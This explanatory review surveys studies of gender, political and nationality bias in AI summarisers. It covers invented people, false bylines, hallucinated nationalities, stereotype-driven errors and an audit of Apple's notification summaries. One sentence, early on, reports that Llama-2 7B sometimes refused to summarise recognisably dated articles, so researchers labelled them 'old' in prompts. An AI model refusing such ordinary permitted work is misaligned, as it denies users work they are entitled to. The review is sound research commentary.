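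The models had clear demographic preferences, but these mostly did not appear in their summaries. This fits the intuition that a source limits how much bias a model can add. However, each request is about one applicant, so the summariser doesn't have to choose between a man and a woman. The experiment supports the finding that summaries treat the genders similarly, but it can't confirm the finding about who gets mentioned.

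Many of the people in Steen and Markert's articles are historical figures, so swapping their gender can contradict well-known facts. The researchers described the articles as "old" in their prompts because Llama-2 7B sometimes refused to summarise texts that were recognisably dated. They tested only men and women, and signalled gender only through names, pronouns and titles. The results are also limited to English, where a swap requires few changes. In a language that also marks gender on adjectives and verbs, a program would have to rewrite much more of the text.

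### When the people are famous

Zhou and Tan's *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization* (2023) reports a different outcome from swapping politicians' names. They collected online news from 2020 and 2021, including 157,648 articles that mention Donald Trump but not Joe Biden and 85,952 that mention Biden but not Trump. They replaced each man's name with the other's, and also with Barack Obama's and George W. Bush's. Then they compared how one extractive system (PreSumm) and three abstractive ones (BART, Pegasus and ProphetNet) summarized the original and altered articles.

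When Zhou and Tan replaced Trump with any of the other presidents, all three abstractive systems used the new name in their summaries more often than they had used Trump's. When they replaced Biden with Trump, the systems used Trump's name less often than they had used Biden's. The results for PreSumm were less consistent.

The swap also changed how the summaries described the men. Most of the systems used the title "Vice President" more when summarising articles about Biden, even articles from 2021, when he was President. All four had learned to summarise from CNN/DM, whose articles date from 2007 to 2015, and Biden was Vice President for most of that time. The abstractive systems also used the word "administration" less when summarising articles about Trump, which Zhou and Tan interpreted as presenting his presidency as more individual. The summaries changed most when the article was mainly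 about the politician, as in reports on impeachment, and least when he was one of many people involved, as in reports on Covid-19.

Both studies tested BART and Pegasus models trained on the same news collection. The models mentioned men and women almost equally in Steen and Markert's test, but named one president less often than the others in Zhou and Tan's. The most likely reason is that the models had learned a great deal about Trump and Biden from years of news coverage and almost nothing about a Diana Marsh, whose first name indicates little besides her gender. If so, a summariser's choice of content can depend on who a person is, but a first name and a pronoun give too little information to change it much.

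The sizes of the two results are hard to compare, though. Zhou and Tan report whether each difference is statistically significant, and with more than 150,000 pairs of summaries, even a tiny difference can be significant. They also count how often a summary uses the name, relative to its length, whereas Steen and Markert check whether the person appears at all. A summary that calls Trump "the president" after the first sentence would lower Zhou and Tan's count without leaving him out. The abstractive systems also tended to write slightly longer summaries for Trump, so the same number of mentions gives him a lower rate.

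Zhou and Tan reject the conclusion that the summaries are "anti-Trump", and they decline to say what an ideal summariser would do. Treating both versions of an article the same is a less obvious standard when the swap is between politicians than when it is between genders. An article about Trump's impeachment becomes false when it names Biden instead, so a summariser that treats the two versions differently may be responding to the falsehood.

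## The people that summaries invent

The seven summarisers in the name-swapping experiment mentioned the men and women in their articles about equally often. They also named people who were not in the articles, and between 81% and 94% of those whose gender Steen and Markert could infer were men. This is the clearest gender bias in the experiment, but some of the "invented" people are real politicians whose names the researchers had changed, and news is mostly about men.

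### How the score works

Steen and Markert used the mixed set of articles, in which half the people are men and half are women. For each summary, their program does the following:

1. It finds every person named in the summary, using standard name-recognition software.
2. It looks for each of them in the article. To match, a name must contain the last name of someone in the article, and any other word in it must be a title or that person's first name.
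3. It counts a person without a match as invented, provided that at least one word of the name appears nowhere in the article.
4. It infers the invented person's gender from Wikipedia or, failing that, from census records.

The score is the total variation distance between the shares of men and women among these people and an even split, so it runs from 0 to 0.5, as HELM's does.

BART trained on CNN/DM, for example, produced 267 mentions of invented people with a known gender, 238 of men and 29 of women. Men's share is 238/267, or 89%, so the score is 0.89 − 0.50 = 0.39.

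To infer gender, the program looks for an English Wikipedia article whose title is exactly the person's name. It accepts only pages about people, identified by categories containing words such as "births" or "deaths", and checks whether male or female pronouns are more common. It skips single-word names because they are too easy to misidentify. If Wikipedia has no match, the program compares the words of the name with first names from the 1990 US census. Names that remain ambiguous don't count towards the score.

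Wikipedia covers men better than women, which could skew the count, but Steen and Markert inspected the names that the lookup failed to find and saw no evidence that it did. The census step also has a small flaw because it checks every word in a name. An invented Ruth Thomas could match both the female and the male list and be left out of the count, while an invented Peter Thomas would count as a man.

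The researchers checked 140 summaries by hand. The program had marked 40 people in them as invented, but 13 of these were in the original articles. Five of the 13 errors came from an article about a family, "The Beebes", whom the program had not recognised as people. The errors hardly affect the score, because the program had assigned a gender to only two of the 13 people.

### How often summarisers invented people

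The table shows the results for 13,660 summaries per model. The last column gives the number of invented mentions with a known gender per 100 summaries.

| Summariser | Men | Women | Men's share | Score | 95% interval | Per 100 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART (CNN/DM) | 238 | 29 | 89% | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.47 | 2.0 |
| BART (XSum) | 1,465 | 212 | 87% | 0.37 | 0.31 to 0.43 | 12.3 |
| Pegasus (CNN/DM) | 170 | 24 | 88% | 0.38 | 0.14 to 0.50 | 1.4 |
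| Pegasus (XSum) | 662 | 153 | 81% | 0.31 | 0.22 to 0.39 | 6.0 |
| Llama-2 chat 7B | 290 | 32 | 90% | 0.38 | 0.30 to 0.45 | 2.4 |
| Llama-2 chat 13B | 545 | 35 | 94% | 0.44 | 0.40 to 0.48 | 4.2 |
| Llama-2 chat 70B | 259 | 26 | 91% | 0.41 | 0.29 to 0.48 | 2.1 |

All seven intervals exclude zero, so every summariser invented more men than women. (The counts for Llama-2 7B give a score of 0.40, slightly above the reported 0.38.)

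Most of the summarisers rarely invented people. BART trained on CNN/DM mentioned an invented person about once in every 50 summaries, but BART trained on XSum did so once in every eight. About half of the people named by the XSum version of BART were invented, as were a third of those named by the XSum version of Pegasus. For the other five models, the figure was between 1% and 5%. Steen and Markert point out that the XSum reference summaries, from which these models learned, also contain details that are missing from the articles.

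The score doesn't reflect how often a summariser invents people. Pegasus trained on XSum has the lowest score and Llama-2 13B the highest, yet they invented 509 and 510 more men than women, respectively. Because the articles were evenly balanced, one can estimate that the invented people raise men's share of everyone named in the summaries by BART trained on XSum from about half to about two-thirds. In the summaries by Llama-2 70B, men's share stays below 51%, although that model's score is slightly higher than BART's.

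The counts also include many repeats, because each article appears in 20 versions and a model can make the same invention in every one. BART trained on XSum mentioned Boris Yeltsin 60 times and Helmut Kohl and François Mitterrand 40 times each, which suggests that each name came from only two or three articles. The confidence intervals allow for this repetition because the resampling draws whole articles. For Pegasus trained on CNN/DM, the interval for the share of men runs from 64% to 100%.

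### Political figures and false bylines

Steen and Markert looked at the ten names that each model invented most often and found that most belong to one of two kinds.

The first kind of invented person is a public figure from the time of the articles. Llama-2 7B most often invented mentions of Mikhail Gorbachev (36), Richard Nixon (29), Boris Yeltsin (23) and the East German leader Erich Honecker (20). Pat Nixon, with 12 mentions, was the only woman in the top ten.

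Many of these people were in the original articles. Suppose an article about Mikhail Gorbachev becomes one about Robert Gorbachev in one version and Diana Gorbachev in another. If the model recognises the story and writes "Mikhail Gorbachev", the program records an invented man in both cases, even though the model has only renamed someone already in the story. The new name keeps Robert's gender but changes Diana's.

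Models also supply first names when an article gives only a title and surname, such as "Mr. Bush". *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) separates true hallucinations from false ones. On an unaltered article, adding "Mikhail" would usually be true and harmless, but a model can also guess wrong. BART trained on XSum named George W. Bush 315 times and George H. W. Bush 25 times. The other names suggest that many of the articles date from around 1990, so BART probably often named the son in place of the father.

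Steen and Markert link these errors to research on knowledge conflicts, in which a text contradicts what a model learned in training. *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models* (2024) studies such conflicts over named entities, and cites earlier work on outdated facts and people's nationalities. The previous section described a similar effect, in which summarisers called Joe Biden "Vice President" when he was President. Steen and Markert attribute the excess of men among invented people to the news of the period, which was mostly about men.

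The second kind is false bylines. BART and Pegasus sometimes credited an article to a journalist or commentator who had nothing to do with it, and the versions trained on CNN/DM credited CNN contributors. BART named Bob Greene 69 times, David Frum 53 times and Peter Bergen 41 times, which together make up 163 of its 238 male mentions. Frida Ghitis, another CNN contributor, accounts for 15 of its 29 female mentions.

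BART used the surnames "Greene", "Frum" and "Bergen" alone another 179 times, and the program did not assign these a gender. If they refer to the same three men, the male share of BART's inventions rises from 89% to 93%.

The versions trained on XSum picked up a formula from the BBC. In many summaries, they introduced the text as one of a series of letters from African-American journalists, named a writer and added a short summary. The writer Farai Sevenzo appears 352 times in BART's summaries, more than anyone else. Sevenzo alone does not account for the bias, since 84% of the remaining people with a known gender are men.

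Steen and Markert consider false bylines worse than the political names because the bylines are always wrong and credit people, mostly men, who may already be well known. Most of Llama-2's inventions, by contrast, were figures from the articles' period, which Steen and Markert confirmed by hand.

Later chat models still name the wrong authors when asked who wrote a text. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 academic papers and asked for the authors. The error rate, which counts both false and missing names, was above 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for highly cited ones. However, these models had no source to consult and were asked to name authors, whereas BART and Pegasus added authors to summaries that didn't need any.

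### Whether the changed names caused the bias

The experiment may have caused some of these errors by changing the names in the original articles. A model given an article about a Diana Gorbachev may "correct" the name to Mikhail.

Steen and Markert tested this in a rerun with new last names. The table compares the scores. Its last two columns show the share of people named in the summaries who were invented, first in the gender experiment and then in the race experiment, which also used new first and last names.

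| Summariser | Score, original last names | Score, new last names | 95% interval, new last names | Invented, gender test | Invented, race test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART (CNN/DM) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.38 to 0.49 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| BART (XSum) | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.24 to 0.34 | 51% | 46% |
| Pegasus (CNN/DM) | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.24 to 0.50 | 3.3% | 4.4% |
| Pegasus (XSum) | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.21 to 0.33 | 34% | 38% |
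| Llama-2 chat 7B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.28 to 0.43 | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama-2 chat 13B | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.18 to 0.42 | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Llama-2 chat 70B | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 1.2% | 0.5% |

With new last names, three scores rose and four fell. Only Llama-2 13B's score changed much, from 0.44 to 0.32, and 82% of the people it invented were still men. In a doctoral dissertation at Heidelberg University, *Holistic Evaluation of Text Summarization*, Steen reports the same scores for the seven models and concludes that the bias is not a side effect of keeping the last names.

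The race experiment suggests that the original last names affected how often the chat models invented people. When both the first and last names were new, the two larger Llama-2 models invented less than half as many people, relative to the number they named. BART and Pegasus showed no drop. The comparison is rough because the race experiment used fewer articles and different first names. But it fits the idea that recognisable last names had prompted the chat models to restore the original names, while false bylines had little to do with who was in the article.

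Changing last names doesn't remove every clue, either. An article about the leader of the Soviet Union still points to Gorbachev, even under another name. Counting the invented people in summaries of the unaltered articles would be a more direct test. Steen and Markert summarised those articles too, but they report only the length of the summaries and the number of people named, not how many were invented. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how many of the political names would appear in ordinary use. This objection applies less to the false bylines, since changing the names of people in an article gives a model no reason to credit the article to Bob Greene.

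### Equal shares or the news's own shares

The other objection is that an even split may be the wrong baseline. Most people in the news are men, so a model trained on news adds no bias of its own if it invents people in the same proportions.

How much bias remains under this standard depends on the news collection used for comparison. Male words make up 62% of the gendered words in CNN/DM and 74% in XSum. If each model is compared with the collection it was trained on, BART and Pegasus would score about 0.27 and 0.26 for CNN/DM, and 0.13 and 0.07 for XSum. These references are imperfect because they count words, whereas the hallucination score counts named people.

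OntoNotes, the collection that supplied the test articles, offers a closer comparison. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) found in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* that over 80% of the people called "he" or "she" in OntoNotes were male. Mentions of men were also more than twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title. The share of men may therefore be even higher among senior officials, who make up many of the invented names.

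If 80% is the reference, the excess of men falls to between 1 and 14 percentage points. An invented population that is 80% male scores 0.30 on the original scale, so a summariser clearly exceeds the news's own skew only if its whole interval lies above 0.30. Llama-2 13B and, narrowly, BART trained on XSum meet this test with the original last names, but with new last names only BART trained on CNN/DM and Llama-2 70B do. No summariser clearly exceeds the reference in both runs, so there is only weak evidence that these models invent men more often than the news's own skew would predict.

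The inventions can still skew the gender balance a reader sees. The test articles were half men and half women by design, so an even split matches the source in this experiment. Someone who reads BART's XSum-style summaries of these articles meets about twice as many men as women. On ordinary news that is already 80% male, the same inventions would barely change the proportions.

The remedy depends less on the choice of reference, because a summariser that never invents anyone has no hallucination bias under any reference. Since invented people are errors, Steen and Markert suggest making summarisers more faithful to their sources. *HALF* applies the score to newer models and treats a high score as a representational harm, whereas Steen and Markert compare the harm to that of inclusion bias, which they class as allocative.

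### Stories with no source to follow

Stories show more directly which gender a model assigns when no text specifies one. The UW News article *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (August 2026) publicised a University of Washington study of talking animals, *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026). The researchers asked six models to continue a story in up to three sentences, starting from a line in which an animal says that it must go somewhere and then arrives. They generated 23,800 stories using seven animals, four places and different temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is.

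Software then identified which pronouns referred to the animal, and its labels closely matched the researchers' own on 200 stories. The table shows the results alongside answers that 1,327 people gave to an almost identical prompt. The last column leaves out stories that gave the animal no gender.

| Writer | No gender | Male | Female | Male share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 78% |
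| Mistral Medium | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 97% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 75% |

In most stories, the models called the animal "it" or repeated its name. When they chose a gender, they chose male 95% of the time, which would score 0.45 on the scale for invented people. Only 513 stories had a female animal, and about half of those were about cats. Of 3,400 stories about bears, eight had a female bear.

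Finkley and colleagues report that the models were six times less likely than people to imagine a female animal. However, the people all wrote about an animal going to a river. In the models' river stories, 2.8% of the animals were female, so the gap is closer to five times when only river stories are compared. The people were also readers of *The Pudding*, an online magazine, who volunteered for a survey, so they may not represent the wider public.

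Walsh, the study's senior author, told UW News that AI companies may be using neutral language to avoid gender bias in ambiguous cases, and that this has nearly erased female animals. The team could not test this explanation, because most of the models are proprietary.

Stories about people at work give the opposite result. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to open a story about a character in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation, and inferred the character's gender from the name. Every model invented more women than US workforce figures would predict. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five. Both studies tested GPT-4o, which made far more of its animals male than female, but the share of men among its workers was on average 19 percentage points below their share of the actual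 workforce.

Chen and colleagues think that later training, in which developers adjust a model's behaviour using example answers and human ratings, may have caused the excess of women. As evidence, they report that GPT-2 XL, which predates the widespread use of such training, made 82% of its main characters men. But GPT-2 XL differs from newer models in many other ways, including size and training text, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

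If the same model can favour men in one kind of story and women in another, neither result reliably predicts gender bias in its summaries. A summariser also works from a source, so it seldom needs to add anyone. Most of the frequently invented people in Steen and Markert's study were specific public figures the models had memorised, not characters whose gender the models had to choose.

The stories are more relevant when a source doesn't specify someone's gender. If an article quotes "the head of finance" without a name, a summariser that writes "he" assigns a gender the source didn't give, as a storyteller does. The hallucination score misses these cases because it counts only named people.

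## Invented facts about people who are in the source

A summary can also include invented facts about someone in the source, such as a nationality, an achievement or a character trait. These errors are easy to miss because the name is right and the rest of the sentence may be too. They are evidence of bias if they vary with the person's demographic group, and researchers have studied this most closely for nationality.

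### Nationalities guessed from names

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, tested summaries of short biographies. They took the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles about roughly 9,000 people, all of which stated the person's nationality, and replaced each person's name with that of someone from another country, changing nothing else. A faithful summary would still give the nationality stated in the text.

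One biography describes Antoine Richard, a former French athlete who won the national 100 metres title five times. The researchers changed his name in the text to Naoki Tsukahara, and a BART summariser trained on XSum wrote that he was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father and a French mother. The biography mentions neither Tokyo nor his parents. Another text introduced Jung Lee as a French writer born in Paris, but BART called him one of South Korea's best-known writers.

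The researchers counted a hallucination whenever a summary gave the nationality associated with the new name instead of the one in the biography. They sampled 400 altered biographies for each pair of countries. BART made this error in 12.9% of summaries overall, but the rate was 27.1% for Asian names, 13.1% for European names, 3.7% for African names and 2.8% for names from the Americas.

The rates behind these regional averages differ widely between countries. Averaging the published rates for each pair of countries gives about 35% for Korean names and 33% for Japanese and Vietnamese names, but 16% for Chinese names, which is below the 18% for French names. The rate also depended on whose biography the name was inserted into. When a European name replaced an Asian or African one, BART gave the European nationality in 21% of summaries, compared with 6% when it replaced an American or another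 European name.

BART almost never made the error with Cuban or Tanzanian names, but this may be partly because only invented nationalities that matched the name's own country were counted. A summary that called someone with a Cuban name Spanish, or someone with a Tanzanian name Kenyan, would not count as a hallucination. Names from countries that share a language with others may therefore cause more errors than these rates show.

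Many of the names belong to public figures, so BART might have recognised the person instead of guessing from the name. To check, Ladhak and colleagues repeated the test with names from outside Wikipedia and found rates of 4% for German names, 2% for French, 26% for Chinese and 32% for Vietnamese. (The Vietnamese rates match the first run for every country, so they may not come from new names.) The German and French rates fell from averages of about 12% and 18% in the first run, which suggests that BART had recognised many of the Europeans. The rate for Chinese names rose, which recognition can't explain.

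In ordinary biographies, people's names usually match their nationalities, so a nationality guessed from the name would usually be right. The errors would affect people whose names suggest a different country. For example, a summary would describe a French writer with Korean parents as Korean.

### Tracing the guesses to pre-training

A summariser such as BART first learns general patterns of language from a large amount of text (pre-training), then is trained further on articles paired with summaries (fine-tuning). To find out which stage produced the guesses, Ladhak and colleagues tested BART and Pegasus before fine-tuning. They gave each model a sentence about a named person's citizenship, with the country left blank, and checked whether the model's first choice was the country associated with the name.

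BART chose correctly for 71% of Asian names, 55% of European names, 35% of African names and 14% of names from the Americas. Pegasus was less accurate, but also did best on Asian names, at 44%. In general, the better a model could match names to a country before fine-tuning, the more often it inserted that nationality into summaries afterwards. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly, was about 0.8 for both models.

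This is strong evidence that the guesses come from pre-training, though not proof, because the researchers did not change the pre-training to see the effect. They suggest several reasons why Asian names might be worst affected, none of which they tested. The training text may describe Asian people in stereotyped ways. The Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese languages are each closely tied to one country, whereas Swahili, for example, is a national language of both Kenya and Tanzania. Or some names may be easier to recognise by their spelling. If either of the last two reasons is right, the model learned something broadly true about names but wrongly relied on it when the source contradicted it.

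### What lowered the error rate

Pegasus made far fewer of these errors than BART, probably because it copies more, and a summariser that copies a phrase like "from France" doesn't have to guess where the person is from. The passages Pegasus copied from the biography averaged about eight and a half tokens (words or parts of words), compared with two for BART.

The fine-tuning data also mattered. The unsupported details in XSum's reference summaries may teach a model to add its own. When Ladhak and colleagues fine-tuned BART on CNN/DM or *New York Times* articles, it hallucinated nationalities less often, but the rank correlation with the model's earlier guesses was even higher, at 0.91 and 0.94.

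The researchers also changed how much of the model they fine-tuned. Fine-tuning normally adjusts all of a model's parameters, but they tried training only small extra layers, called adapters, and training only the model's last layer. Both methods reduced the errors, even though they leave most of what the model learned in pre-training untouched.

Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025), in *AdvSumm*, tried a different remedy on the same biographies. During fine-tuning, their method slightly alters the model's internal representation of an article in the direction that would most damage the summary. The model must learn to produce the right summary anyway, which should make it less sensitive to small changes such as an unfamiliar name. They compared this "adversarial training" with back-translation, which adds training articles reworded by translating the originals into German and back.

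The table shows the percentage of summaries with a hallucinated nationality, by the origin of the name. The last column and the overall rate for Pegasus are calculated from the published figures. All the summarisers were trained on XSum.

| Study and summariser | Americas | Africa | Europe | Asia | Overall | Asian rate ÷ European rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladhak: BART, normal fine-tuning | 2.8 | 3.7 | 13.1 | 27.1 | 12.9 | 2.1 |
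| Ladhak: BART, adapters | 2.1 | 1.4 | 8.1 | 12.8 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Ladhak: BART, last layer only | 0.7 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 11.6 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Ladhak: Pegasus | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Gupta: BART, normal fine-tuning | 0.8 | 0.9 | 7.6 | 13.4 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Gupta: BART, back-translation | 1.1 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 8.7 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Gupta: BART, adversarial training | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
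| Gupta: Flan-T5, normal fine-tuning | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| Gupta: Flan-T5, adversarial training | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 6.1 |

The two studies' figures for normally fine-tuned BART differ by more than a factor of two, so it is safer to compare rows within a study than across studies. Adversarial training cut BART's overall rate by about two-thirds but barely changed Flan-T5's, which was already low. Gupta and colleagues think Flan-T5 may have started lower because its developers had trained it to follow instructions on a wide range of tasks.

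Most of the remedies lowered scores on ROUGE, which measures overlap with human-written summaries out of 100. BART's score fell by about one point with adapters, nearly four with last-layer training and more than three with adversarial training. Neither study tested chat models, which mostly use a different design. Gupta and colleagues say their method would need changes to work on them.

### Whether a more faithful summariser is fairer

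Asian names had the highest error rate in every row of the table, whichever remedy was used. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning choices can reduce the number of hallucinations but not change their distribution among nationalities. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the Asian rate was 1.6 times the European rate with adapters and 3.8 times with last-layer training.

In their figures, Asian names were involved in about 60% of all these errors for normally fine-tuned BART and 60% for Pegasus, although Pegasus made only a sixth as many errors. The share was 54% with adapters and 73% with last-layer training.

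Whether a more faithful summariser is fairer depends on the measure. Last-layer training narrowed the gap in error rates between Asian and European names from 14 percentage points to 8.5. The error rate for people with Asian names fell the most, by more than 15 points, but they also made up a larger share of the people the summariser still got wrong.

This qualifies Steen and Markert's suggestion that more faithful summarisers would be less biased. Fewer hallucinations mean fewer people harmed, which is a good reason to reduce them. But their hallucination score would not improve if a summariser invented half as many people and the share of men among them stayed the same. Ladhak and colleagues think changing the distribution may require changes to pre-training.

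In the life-story study by Subbiah and colleagues, the model with the most faithful summaries produced stereotypes more often than a less faithful one. Three psychology researchers read eight interviews in full and rated summaries by three models. They rated Llama 3.1 8B the most faithful, at 3.12 out of 4, compared with 2.71 for both Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B. But they found racial stereotypes in 10% of its summaries and gender stereotypes in 21%, compared with 4% and 17% for Llama 3.2 3B. Llama 3.1 8B also had the largest difference in faithfulness between summaries of women's interviews (3.54) and men's (2.71). The study included only four women and four men, so a single unusual interview could account for much of this difference.

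Attempts to make summaries fairer can make them less faithful. In *LLMs Do Not See Age* (2025), a prompt that drew attention to age improved medical summaries' coverage of age groups but made Qwen hallucinate more.

However, hallucinations do not always favour one nationality. *NameBERT* (2026) examined GPT-4o's responses to 1,041 factual questions whose answers were people's names. GPT-4o got about two-thirds wrong, but the nationalities suggested by its wrong answers largely matched those of the right answers. Its accuracy did vary between groups. The task also differed from BART's, since GPT-4o had to recall a name without a source, whereas BART sometimes contradicted a nationality stated in its source.

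### "First woman" and "first female"

Steen and Markert found that the version of BART trained on XSum repeatedly made remarks like the invented "first female executive", quoted in the first section, when summarising women's appointments to powerful posts. Its summaries contained "first woman" 12 times and "first female" 11 times, but "first man" only once and "first male" never. Steen and Markert found no similar pattern in the other six summarisers.

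The imbalance is striking, but the remark was rare. The single-gender set contains 6,830 versions with only women, so 23 cases amount to roughly one in 300 summaries. Each article has ten female versions, so the 23 cases might come from as few as three articles. The counts are therefore better evidence of the kind of error BART can make than of its frequency.

Steen and Markert interpret the pattern as *markedness*, an idea from grammar. English marks the plural "cats" with an "-s" and leaves the singular "cat" unmarked. *Marked Personas* (2023), a study of stereotypes in language models, credits a 1982 work by Waugh with extending the idea to gender and race. Waugh noted that people tend to treat men as the default, and that American texts usually mention race only when someone isn't white. Writers "mark" the other groups by naming them. Adding "first female" to "chief economist", for example,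 presents a woman in the job as an exception.

The articles did not support the remarks in BART's summaries, so a more faithful summariser would leave them out. But a summariser could draw attention to women's gender without inventing anything, for example by regularly keeping the word "female" when it appears in a source and dropping "male". Each summary would pass a factual check, and only a comparison across many summaries would reveal the difference.

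It isn't clear why only BART did this. The version of Pegasus trained on the same BBC articles did not, so the fine-tuning data can't be the whole explanation.

### Invented praise in reference letters

Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, studied what models add when they write reference letters for men and women. A letter-writer is supposed to add praise, but a summary should leave out anything its source doesn't support. We can therefore infer little about summaries from the rate of invention in letters, though the kinds of invention may still be relevant.

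The researchers took paragraphs from Wikipedia biographies and changed the names and pronouns to make male and female versions. ChatGPT wrote 6,028 letters from these, and Alpaca, a smaller open model, wrote 4,228 usable ones. Classifiers then labelled whether each sentence was formal, whether it was positive and whether it was "agentic". Agentic language presents someone as assertive or a leader, while "communal" language presents them as warm or helpful.

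Both models used a significantly larger share of agentic sentences for men than for women. In ChatGPT's letters, "trailblazer" was among the ten nouns most closely associated with women, which fits the "first female" pattern.

Wan and colleagues checked each sentence of a letter against the whole biography, using a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. They counted a sentence as a hallucination if it did not follow from the biography. Some of their examples fit the stereotypes closely, but they picked these examples by hand. Given the same comedian's biography, ChatGPT praised a woman's "infectious personality" and a man's "natural comedic talent".

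They conclude that hallucinations amplify gender bias, but their statistical tests do not establish this. They compared the invented sentences with the full letters, which include those same sentences. They also used a different test for each gender, checking whether the invented sentences were *more* formal, positive or agentic than the full letter for men, and *less* so for women.

In ChatGPT's letters for women, the invented sentences were significantly less agentic than the full letters. The one-sided test for men checked whether the invented sentences were more agentic, and gave a p-value of 1.00. A p-value that close to 1 means the difference ran the opposite way, so men's invented sentences were less agentic too. In all six comparisons, whenever the test was significant for one gender, the other gender's p-value was 0.99 or 1.00, so invented sentences differed from the full letters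 in the same direction for men and women.

The bias could still be larger in the invented sentences if they lowered agency more for women than for men. To find out, the researchers would have to compare the gender gap in invented sentences with the gap in sentences the biographies support.

### Whether stereotypes cause the errors

A test that changes only one detail of a text can show more directly whether stereotypes lead to errors. *Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, with more than 11,000 short texts and multiple-choice questions. The texts are based on BBQ, the set of questions about social groups that *HELM Safety* uses, and cover stereotypes about gender, age, disability, religion and social class.

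Each scene involves several people, and the text settles the answer. In one, two neighbours receive bad news, and one has to keep the other calm so that she won't break a coffee table. A friend with a guitar is also mentioned. The question is who reacted violently. The researchers wrote three versions of each scene:

- The **pro-stereotype** version matches a stereotype. Here, the violent neighbour would be the one with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).
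- The **anti-stereotype** version reverses the roles, so the neighbour with PTSD is the one who keeps the other calm.
- The **non-stereotype** version gives both people the same social attribute, so the stereotype can't distinguish them.

Because the wording and the order of events stay the same, a difference in errors between versions should come from the changed attributes. The researchers tested these differences with McNemar's test, which looks only at pairs in which the model answered one version correctly and the other incorrectly. If *b* pairs went wrong only in the anti-stereotype version and *c* only in the pro-stereotype version, the test statistic is:

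X = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

A value above about 3.84 counts as significant. For example, 60 errors of one kind and 30 of the other give X = 900 ÷ 90 = 10.

All seven models made the most errors on anti-stereotype texts and the fewest on pro-stereotype ones. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues compared each pair of versions for every model and type of stereotype, and 85 of the 105 comparisons were significant.

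| Comparison | Significant results, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Anti-stereotype and non-stereotype | 34 |
| Anti-stereotype and pro-stereotype | 32 |
| Pro-stereotype and non-stereotype | 19 |

The evidence that contradicting a stereotype causes errors is therefore stronger than the evidence that matching one prevents them. For gender, error rates differed significantly between pro- and anti-stereotype texts in six of the seven models. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, which had error rates below 6% on all three versions.

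The size of the effect is harder to judge because the researchers' main tables give values of X, which depend on the amount of data as well as the strength of the effect. For example, 60 errors against 30 would give X = 10, while the same imbalance in ten times as many pairs, 600 against 300, would give X = 100. Zhang and colleagues find it interesting that some accurate models have high values, but a high value does not mean that stereotypes caused many errors. Five models got more than 12% of anti-stereotype texts wrong, and that figure includes errors unrelated to stereotypes.

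The experiment also changed the stereotype in the text, not the bias in the model, so it shows only that models misread texts more often when the people in them defy a stereotype. Similarly, BART replaced Naoki Tsukahara's French nationality with the one it associated with the name. In both cases, the people most at risk are those who don't fit the associations the model has learned.

How far this applies to summaries is uncertain, because the models chose from four people and did not write anything. The closest equivalent in a summary would be crediting one person with something another did. Zhang and colleagues found that stereotypes affected how often the model made this kind of error, confusing the two people with contrasting attributes, but had no significant effect on how often it chose a bystander, such as the friend with the guitar.

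The models also gave almost as much probability to the words of their answers when they confused the two people as when they answered correctly. A program that looks for hallucinations by flagging low-probability text would therefore tend to miss these errors.

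## An audit of Apple's notification summaries

AI Forensics, a non-profit, tested whether Apple Intelligence mixes people up in ways that follow stereotypes. Apple Intelligence is the set of AI features built into Apple's phones, tablets and computers, and it summarises incoming notifications, texts and emails on hundreds of millions of devices. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* notes that the summaries appear on the lock screen or in the inbox without users asking for them.

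AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) reports systematic bias in Apple's notification summaries. In some tests the fault was in which true details the model kept, and in others the model stated something as fact that the source left open.

### How the researchers reached the model

Apple's model writes the summaries on the device from private messages, so outsiders cannot easily collect real ones. The researchers instead built an app with the Foundation Models framework, which Apple (2025) opened to outside developers with iOS 26. The app sent the model texts that the researchers had chosen or constructed, rather than users' notifications, and recorded the summaries.

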